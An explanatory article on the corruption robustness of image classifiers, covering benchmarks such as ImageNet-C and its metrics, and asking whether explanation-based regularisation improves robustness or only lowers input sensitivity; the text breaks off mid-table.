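# Corruption robustness of image classifiers and whether explanation-based regularisation improves it

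## What corruption robustness and explanation-based regularisation are

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "zebra" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Corruption robustness is how well its labels stay correct when noise, blur, bad weather, poor light or heavy compression has damaged the picture. Explanation-based regularisation is a family of training methods that estimate which pixels in each training picture drove the prediction, then penalise the classifier if that estimate breaks some rule, for instance if the pixels lie in the background. The methods grew out of attempts to stop classifiers from relying on misleading parts of a picture. It is less settled whether they also protect against corruption, and if so why.

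### The classifier, its loss and a penalty

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. The input x is a grid of pixel values. The network outputs one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them on a large set of labelled images, so no one has to write rules for recognising each class.

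Training lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one picture equals $-\log \hat{y}_c$, where $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. At each step, the training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so two networks with the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one identifies ducks by their bills and the other by the pond.

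A penalty adds a second quantity to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta)$$

Here R is whatever the designer wants to keep small, and λ, the regularisation strength, sets how much R counts relative to the task loss. With λ = 2, a change that lowers R by one unit is worth making as long as it raises the task loss by less than two. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. When λ is very large, the task loss hardly counts, and Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, found that the network then did no better than random guessing. Ross advised choosing λ so that the two terms are roughly the same size, and an error of a factor of ten made little difference.

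Values of λ from different papers are not comparable, because each penalty has its own units. Ross mostly used 1,000. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried values from 0 to 1 with a different penalty. Over that range, accuracy fell only from 93.60% to 92.82% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

### Corruption, shift and attack

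A classifier can do well on new images from the same source as its training set and still fail in use. Three causes of failure are worth distinguishing.

Common corruptions are non-malicious damage to images, which researchers imitate with fixed algorithms at graded severities. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists fifteen, most with everyday causes. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves, and frost when ice crystals coat the lens. A person can usually still name the subject of a corrupted photograph, but classifiers become much less accurate. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, correctly labels 69.2% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs and 32.9% of those in ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies.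 These figures are its clean accuracy and corrupted accuracy, and the difference of 36.3 percentage points is its accuracy drop.

People use the word "robust" in two senses. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as accuracy on corrupted images, whereas *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) counts a network as robust when its performance on corrupted images is close to its performance on clean ones. A classifier that does equally badly on clean and corrupted images is robust by the second definition but not by the first, so a claim of improved robustness should report both the accuracy on corrupted images and the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy.

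Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. It includes corruption, but also shifts that leave image quality alone and change what the images show, or how often. A common example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against backgrounds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear by water and most landbirds on land, while some test images swap the backgrounds. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, report that a ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 98% on the usual combinations to 41% on the swapped ones, which is below chance. Shifts in proportion can also do harm. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, describe a diagnostic tool trained on radiographs of mostly White patients and then used in a country where 90% of the population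 is Asian.

Adversarial changes are small alterations that someone computes from a network to make it fail. The simplest method shifts every pixel slightly up or down, whichever raises the loss. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) used a stronger version that repeats this step forty times. It cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 95.00% to 0.01% without changing any pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

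Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference between corruption and attack into two formulas. For a classifier f, pictures x with labels y, and a set C of corruptions c, corruption robustness is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes δ within a small budget b:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

The corruptions in the average come from a list fixed without reference to the classifier, whereas the δ in the minimum depends on the classifier. There is no reason to expect progress on one measure to carry over to the other, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) gives evidence that greater adversarial robustness does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions. This matters because much of the research on explanation penalties tests them under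 adversarial attack or on swapped backgrounds, and readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about noise and blur.

### Input gradients and attribution maps

Ordinary training holds the picture fixed and asks how the loss responds to the parameters. The input gradient comes from doing the reverse: hold the parameters fixed and take the derivative of the loss, or of a class score, with respect to each pixel. For a small change ε to the picture, a class score f obeys

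$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \nabla_x f(x) \cdot \varepsilon$$

The size of the input gradient measures how sensitive the score is to slight changes in the pixels. Attackers follow this gradient, and several kinds of explanation are also computed from it.

An attribution map is an explanation that scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the prediction. The simplest is the gradient map, which shows the absolute value of the input gradient at each pixel. It takes little compute but tends to look noisy. Ross points out that it can also be close to zero, even at pixels that matter, when an image lies far from the boundary between classes.

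Integrated gradients get around that by adding up gradients along a straight path from a blank image x′ to the real picture x. For pixel i the attribution is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

and in practice a program approximates the integral with a sum; Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used 200 steps.

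*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. For the older networks in the paper, this produces a heat map of 14 by 14 cells, which can show where a cat is but is too coarse to pick out details such as its whiskers.

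None of these maps directly shows a network's reasons. Setpal and Liu prove that, for HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, one can add any pattern to the maps of all classes without changing the predicted probabilities, as long as every map gets the same pattern. A penalty on such a map might therefore fall to zero with no change in what the network does. They instead use the difference between the maps of two classes, which cancels the added pattern.

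Explanation robustness, meaning how little an explanation map changes when the input changes slightly, also differs from keeping the prediction correct. In one comparison by Jiao and colleagues, training raised the agreement between the maps of a picture and its mirror image from 0.14 to 0.27 on their scale, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points.

### A penalty on the explanation

Put an attribution map A(x) into the penalty and the general form of explanation-based regularisation appears:

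$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(A(x)\big)$$

The methods differ mainly in how they define a good map. In one family, a person or another program marks the irrelevant pixels of each training picture, such as the hospital tag in the corner of a chest X-ray, with a mask $m$. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, write the penalty for this family as the sum over pictures of $\|A(x)\odot m\|^2$, which multiplies the map by the mask pixel by pixel and pushes the result towards zero. Ross's original penalty is of this type, with the input gradient as the map. Jiao and colleagues need no mask, since they only require the map of a flipped picture to match the flipped map of the original. Medina and colleagues train a second network to recognise the background and penalise overlap between its Grad-CAM map and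 that of the main classifier. Setpal and Liu build the constraint into the cross-entropy itself instead of adding a term.

Explanation-based regularisation still needs the task loss. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) found in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* that when they trained on the explanation terms alone, the maps came to resemble the object's outline but accuracy collapsed. A classifier can therefore perform badly even when its relevance maps match the object.

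Photographs of cows tend to contain green pasture, so a network can score well by detecting pasture, but it then fails on cows standing elsewhere. Explanation-based regularisation aims to use a penalty to shift the network's reliance from the pasture to the cow, so that changing the pasture doesn't cause errors. Ross's premise is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. For corruption, the hypothesis is that a model that relies on the right evidence should still classify an image correctly when the rest of it is damaged.

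That last step does not necessarily follow, because fog, noise and blur cover the cow as well as the field. Relying on the cow protects the network only against damage outside it, unless the features the network uses on the cow also survive corruption (perhaps its outline more than the texture of its coat). A map of where the evidence lies does not show whether they do. Results on corrupted pictures are mixed. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network with seven explanation-based methods, including their own, three lowered its error on ImageNet-C and four raised it.

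### The rival hypothesis

Where an explanation penalty does help, a rival hypothesis is that it helps only by making the model less sensitive to its input. A network can lower the penalty by relying on pixels outside the mask, or by reducing the importance of every pixel at once. Heo and colleagues observed the second effect, finding that the penalty smooths the whole model unless the importance scores are well normalised. In Ross's formula, a mask that marks every pixel as irrelevant turns the explanation penalty into a plain penalty on the size of the input gradient. This is known as gradient-norm regularisation, and it can improve generalisation by itself even though it contains no information about what the right evidence is.

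Noack and colleagues rewarded a network for matching its gradient maps to target maps from a second, attack-resistant network, and also penalised the size of the gradients. They then repeated the training with the pixels of each target map randomly scrambled. On handwritten digits under a fairly strong attack, ordinary training gave 9.32% accuracy, the genuine maps 66.92% and the scrambled maps 54.36%. The scrambled maps therefore gave nearly four-fifths of the gain, which the researchers attributed to smaller gradients. Gradient size did not explain the whole gain, though, because a plain penalty on the gradients of all classes produced smaller gradients than the genuine maps did but reached only 60.58%. Both the smaller gradients and the content of the maps seem to have helped. These results are for attacks, so they don't show how much each would contribute under blur or fog.

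Viviano and colleagues studied whether correcting a network's maps goes along with better generalisation. On an artificial task, networks whose maps moved to the right place also generalised better. On real medical images with a shift between training and test data, the mask-based methods improved generalisation, but the size of the improvement did not correspond strongly to how much a method corrected the maps. This counts against the idea that these methods help by making networks use the right evidence, although it does not show that lower sensitivity is the cause.

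If explanation-based regularisation improves robustness because of the content of the explanations, scrambling them should remove most of the gain, and a plain gradient penalty tuned with equal care should improve robustness less. If the gain comes entirely from lower sensitivity, scrambled explanations and the gradient penalty should each work as well as the original explanations.

That comparison requires several steps, and their order matters. The first is to choose the tests, since a result on swapped backgrounds cannot stand in for one on noise. The second is to find which corruptions reduce the unmodified classifier's accuracy, and how. The third is to repeat runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data, to measure how much accuracy varies by chance. The fourth is to choose simple remedies for comparison, such as adding noise to the training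 images, because an explanation penalty has to beat them to be worth using. The last two are to train with the penalty and then run the controls with scrambled maps and plain gradient penalties.

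## Choosing the tests: common corruptions, added noise and shifted datasets

The standard test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by corrupting the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. A smaller set, CIFAR-10-C, contains corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Both use images from outside the training set, so a classifier's score depends on how well it generalises to new images as well as how well it tolerates corruption.

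### ImageNet-C and its relatives

The fifteen corruptions fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (stray pixels of the wrong colour)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

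Each corruption is applied at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of every photograph and 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so the fog pattern, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do it to say so. A network trained on the test corruptions can score almost perfectly on them but improve little on others, as Mu and Gilmer (2019) show in *MNIST-C*. They fine-tuned a small network for handwritten digits on all 31 of their corruptions, and its mean accuracy rose to 98.0%. When they left the tested corruption out of the training set each time, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

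MNIST-C uses fifteen of those 31 corruptions. Unlike the fifteen in ImageNet-C, they include rotation and zigzag lines but not Gaussian noise. Two of them, translation and an edge filter, account for more than half of the ordinary network's errors on corrupted digits, so the average error is a poor measure of robustness to the other thirteen.

ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some papers also use them for testing, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) averages over all nineteen corruptions. For the CIFAR version, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts nineteen, while Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) use fifteen in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. It's worth checking the count before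 comparing two averages.

How corrupted pictures are stored and resized also matters. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues corrupted their pictures in memory instead, and warn that this choice can affect results, especially for fine-grained corruptions. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that performance is worse on the compressed files. Shrinking a corrupted picture is riskier than compressing it, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of the noise. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) avoids this by testing networks with 64-by-64-pixel inputs on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a version made for small pictures.

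### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. Fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early image network, to put the corruptions on a more equal footing:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

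The mean of the fifteen corruption errors is the mCE. The relative version first subtracts each network's clean error, so that it measures how much performance declines:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 25%, and its error averaged over the five severities is 62% for Gaussian noise and 34% for brightness. The calculation below uses AlexNet's published errors and only these two corruptions, with all figures in percentages.

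| | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Mean of the two corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error | 25.0 | 62.0 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| AlexNet's error | 43.5 | 88.6 | 56.5 | 72.6 |
| Corruption error | | 70.0 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| Relative corruption error | | 82.0 | 69.2 | 75.6 |

The same predictions therefore give 48, 65 or 76, depending on the formula. Papers do not always use the names consistently. Mintun and colleagues use "corruption error" for the plain error rate, without dividing by AlexNet's, and report 58.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7% for the same architecture. AlexNet's error averages 78.9% over the fifteen corruptions, so an mCE is usually about a quarter higher than the plain error. Comparing a plain error of 58 with another paper's mCE of 77 would suggest a large improvement where there was none. The reference model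 can also differ, as in Mu and Gilmer's work, which divides by the errors of their own small network.

Dividing by AlexNet's increase in error also changes how much each corruption counts. Brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13.0 points, so one extra point of error on brightness-corrupted images adds 7.7 points to a classifier's relative corruption error, against 2.2 points for Gaussian noise. The relative mCE can therefore depend heavily on the corruptions that do the least harm, which is a good reason to publish the plain error for each corruption as well.

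### Gaussian noise of rising strength

A simpler test adds one kind of noise and gradually increases it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, each value x becomes

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma\varepsilon,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The tester measures accuracy at σ = 0 and at a series of larger values, then plots the curve. This works on any dataset, and it shows where accuracy starts to fall and whether the curves of two classifiers cross, which an average over severities hides. But it covers only one corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that running a noise-removal program on every picture raised a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program also erased fine detail from pictures with other kinds of damage.

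Curves from different papers are hard to compare because papers measure σ on different pixel scales. A σ of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Many programs also standardise the pixels by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.23 for ImageNet on the 0-to-1 scale. Noise of σ = 0.1 added after that step is equivalent to about 0.023 on the 0-to-1 scale.

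Some papers give the variance of the noise, σ², instead of the standard deviation. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) specifies a variance of 0.26, which means a standard deviation of 0.51. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half the range from black to white, which seems too strong for what the paper calls light corruption. Perhaps the pixels were on another scale, or 0.26 was the standard deviation.

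Clipping weakens the noise by an amount that depends on the image. Half of the random values added to a black pixel are negative, and clipping removes them, which leaves a root-mean-square change of $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71σ. A mid-grey pixel keeps nearly all of the noise if σ is small. The same σ therefore changes a white digit on a black background less than it changes an evenly lit photograph.

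One remedy is to measure the change after clipping and report it next to σ. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) did this for ImageNet-C-type corruptions in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR is $-20\log_{10} r$ decibels, where r is the root-mean-square pixel change, so a lower value means more damage. For Gaussian noise, PSNR fell from 22.3 decibels at severity 1 to 10.6 at severity 5, which correspond to changes of about 0.08 and 0.29.

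### Corruptions outside the original fifteen

A method can do well on ImageNet-C because its altered training pictures resemble the test corruptions, even if none is identical to them. Mintun and colleagues give the example of overlaying shifted copies of a picture, which looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such pictures did better under motion blur, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

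To measure the resemblance, they represented each alteration by the average change f that it causes in the last hidden layer of a network. They then took the distance between the average for a corruption c and the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations a:

$$d = \min_{a} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\|$$

For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance between the training images and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so the network tended to make fewer mistakes on a corruption when its training images were closer to it.

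Their second test set, ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar"), contains ten corruptions chosen from thirty new ones because they were unlike the original fifteen. They adjusted the severities until an ordinary ResNet-50 had similar errors on both sets, 58.1% and 57.7%. So if a method's gain shrinks on the new set, the reason is unlikely to be greater difficulty. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, cut the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet-C̄. Without two of the ten new corruptions, the gain was only 0.2 points. Ten corruptions are also a small sample, and a different ten might rank the methods differently.

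Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, address a different weakness, which is that ImageNet-C treats a photograph as flat. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Their version mixes the clean colour R at each pixel with the light of the atmosphere A, according to the depth d of the scene at that point and the thickness β of the fog:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

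The full set has twenty corruptions, including changes of focus, camera movement, new light sources and objects that block the view. ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so a separate network estimates it. Some of the corruptions need a complete 3D model of the scene, and the ImageNet version in *Suppress and Diversify* has only twelve.

That paper also introduces ImageNetV2-C, which applies the original fifteen corruptions to a newer collection of photographs. It can reveal overfitting to the old photographs but not to the old corruptions. The gain from the paper's training method carried over to new photographs much better than to new corruptions. The method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 3.9 on ImageNetV2-C, but by only 1.9 on the 3D corruptions and 1.2 on ImageNet-C̄.

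Whether a corruption is new also depends on the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge web image collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a network trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even in those collections. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

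LAION-C's distortions are said to be less familiar to networks than ImageNet-C's, partly because networks find them harder. That is weak evidence, since a distortion can also be hard because it hides the object. A comparison of image features supports the claim more directly. The distance from a web collection was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C still tests unfamiliar damage for a network trained only on ImageNet, but a high score is harder to interpret if the network was first trained on web-scale data.

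### Families and severity levels

Becker and colleagues object to the way benchmarks group corruptions. They classify each corruption by its source (the environment, the sensor and optics, the software that processes or compresses the image, or transmission and system faults) and by its appearance, such as noise, blur or poor exposure. Combining the two gives twelve groups.

The cause of a corruption matters as well as its appearance. Blur, for example, can come from poor focus, movement during the exposure or the camera's smoothing software, and a model that handles one of these may fail on another. ImageNet-C groups corruptions partly by appearance, as in "blur", and partly by cause, as in "weather". It puts contrast in the digital family, although Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves relate it to lighting. A family average is therefore poor evidence of how a model will handle any particular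 camera fault.

They also criticise the severity levels. "Severity 3" is only the third setting of a particular program. At that setting, Gaussian noise has a PSNR of 15.8 decibels and JPEG compression 26.7, so the noise changes a typical pixel more than three times as much. Higher levels are not always more severe. Elastic transformation, for example, is milder at severity 3 than at severity 1 by PSNR and two other measures of image quality.

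Becker and colleagues stress that these measures describe the change to the picture and do not predict how hard the picture is to recognise. They tested their scheme on object detectors, which locate things in a scene, and left classification to later work. The criticism of severity numbers applies to classifiers too, but it is not yet known whether the twelve groups sort classifiers' failures better than the original four families.

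### Shifted datasets

Corruption sets damage existing photographs, whereas the sets below use different pictures, mostly undamaged.

ImageNet-V2 differs the least from the original ImageNet. It has 10,000 photographs, collected by the same procedure about a decade later. Classifiers are still less accurate on it, but much of the drop may come from how people selected the pictures. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* cites an analysis in which correcting for a statistical bias in that selection reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6. The dataset has three versions with different selection rules, so reported results should specify which one was used.

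ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch vary the style of the images. According to *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025), ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

ObjectNet contains photographs of objects in many different scenes. Only some of its 313 classes exist in ImageNet, and papers give different counts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use 113 in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, while *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) gives 109. Two results on ObjectNet may therefore be based on different sets of images.

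ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it does not isolate any one kind of change to the images. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower clean accuracy than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The dataset is a poor test for a modified ResNet-50 because the unmodified one scores near zero by construction, so almost any change to its mistakes will look like progress.

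When a test set has fewer classes than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues compute clean accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair, because choosing among 200 labels is easier than among 1,000.

Doing well on corrupted images is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on shifted datasets. In one study, among networks with special training or extra data, robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to the change from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. Exceptions include a combination of two augmentation methods that helped considerably on ImageNet-R. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains carry over when the real shift looks like the artificial corruption. This would explain the mixed results, but they did not test it on real shifts.

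### A better model or a more robust one

A classifier's accuracy on corrupted images can rise simply because it has become more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, with an mCE of 76.7% against AlexNet's 100%. But corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's, giving it a relative mCE of 105.0%.

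Taori and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Their solution is to ask how accurate an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would be on the shifted test. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 ImageNet networks without any robustness method and fitted a straight line, after stretching both axes with the logit function, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a clean accuracy of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

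$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

A positive value means that the model does better than its clean accuracy would predict. It can still be a worse model to use, so they also compute relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model f into f′:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

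Suppose that ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy get 68% on corrupted pictures, and those with 76% get 63%. Adding a penalty lowers a model's clean accuracy from 80% to 76% and its accuracy on corrupted pictures from 68% to 66%. The accuracy drop shrinks from 12 points to 10, and ρ is +3 points, but τ is −2 points because the new model makes more mistakes on corrupted pictures than the old one. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Their ρ averaged 6.7 points, but τ averaged −8.5 points for those with the ResNet-50 architecture. To be useful, a method needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

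However, someone testing one small network on a private dataset does not have 78 others to fit the line to, and would have to train several ordinary networks of different sizes to get even a rough β. If that isn't possible, they can at least report both accuracies before and after the change.

### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method help against sensor noise? | Gaussian noise curve, with shot and impulse noise from ImageNet-C | Pixel scale, clipping and accuracy at σ = 0 |
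| Does it help against everyday damage in general? | ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C, then the matching C̄ set | Plain error for each corruption |
| Does it cope with fog or blur that varies with distance? | 3D Common Corruptions | Whether the depth is measured or estimated |
| Does the gain hold for new photographs? | ImageNet-V2 and ImageNetV2-C | The version of ImageNet-V2 |
| Does it extend to other styles and settings? | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet | Clean accuracy on the same classes |
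| Does the classifier rely less on the background? | Swapped backgrounds, as in Waterbirds | Accuracy on the usual combinations |

None of these tests is designed to cover a change in how common each class is. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) call this label shift in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, and give the example of a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and ill patients and then used where the illness is common.

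A test is badly chosen if researchers set λ, or anything else, by looking at the corruptions on which they report the final result. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main fifteen to show whether a method will generalise. Reporting only one of the fifteen corruptions without giving a reason is also a bad sign, as is reporting a single noise level at which every classifier is either almost perfect or close to guessing.

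By the earlier small-change approximation, weak Gaussian noise changes a class score by a random amount with variance of about $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$. Any penalty that shrinks the input gradient therefore steadies the score against such noise, whatever the attribution map looks like. If an explanation penalty brings a gain only under weak noise, that gain is not evidence against the rival hypothesis that the penalty works by lowering sensitivity.

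## How and why accuracy falls under corruption

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Larger models trained on more data do much better, but at the highest severity even good models misclassify about three in ten of the photographs they label correctly when uncorrupted.

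### Current levels

Comparing the robustness of different architectures can be misleading when their clean accuracy also differs. A convolutional network slides small filters over neighbouring pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at once. Yang and colleagues trained compact networks of both kinds on 100 ImageNet classes. MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, had an mCE of 95.8% and a clean accuracy of 84.6%. EfficientFormer-L1, a small vision transformer, had a much lower mCE (73.7%) but also a much higher clean accuracy (91.6%). MobileViT-S, a hybrid, and Wide ResNet-50, a purely convolutional network, had almost the same clean accuracy (85.4% and 85.6%) and almost the same mCE (88.8% and 88.3%).

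*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 pretrained models on ImageNet-C. Each model was scored only on the images it classified correctly when clean, and the table gives the percentage of these that it got wrong after corruption. BEiTv2-B is a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. The other models in the table are versions of CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match web images to their captions, with 428 million parameters each.

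| Model and training data | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2-B, ImageNet only | 7.7 | 12.1 | 17.4 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 10.4 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 37.9 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 8.5 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 |
| CLIP, EVA02, 2 billion images | 5.4 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 29.6 |

A large vision-language model is therefore not necessarily the safer choice. The comparison with BEiTv2 is a little unfair, because CLIP classified the images without any training on ImageNet labels, but the CLIP models also differ widely from one another. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to how carefully each training set was put together. Across all 36 models, they estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowers it by only 0.5. These figures are averages over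 six kinds of damage, including ImageNet-C, and they are uncertain because the larger models tended to have more data, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### Which corruptions do the most harm

Noise does, in most recent tests. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned CLIP image encoders of different designs on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe, then tested them on nine corruptions at severity 3. These are the accuracies in per cent:

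| Corruption | Family | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Shot noise | noise | 38.6 | 72.4 |
| Impulse noise | noise | 55.9 | 87.4 |
| JPEG compression | digital | 80.6 | 87.3 |
| Frost | weather | 84.2 | 93.9 |
| Snow | weather | 88.4 | 94.9 |
| Contrast | digital | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| Defocus blur | blur | 92.3 | 96.8 |
| Fog | weather | 93.5 | 96.7 |
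| Brightness | weather | 94.8 | 97.7 |

The transformer was more accurate under every corruption, and its lead was by far the largest under noise. Clean accuracy differs by only two points, so it explains little of the gap.

Fog looks almost harmless in this table, partly because CIFAR-10-C's fog is mild. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured a PSNR of 18.0 decibels for fog at severity 3 on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 on ImageNet, where a lower value means a larger change to the pixels. They also tested Label-free CBM, which combines CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder with a layer of named concepts. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5%, and it fell as follows:

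| Corruption | Accuracy at severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | PSNR at severity 5 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 62 | 40 | 9 | 13.4 |
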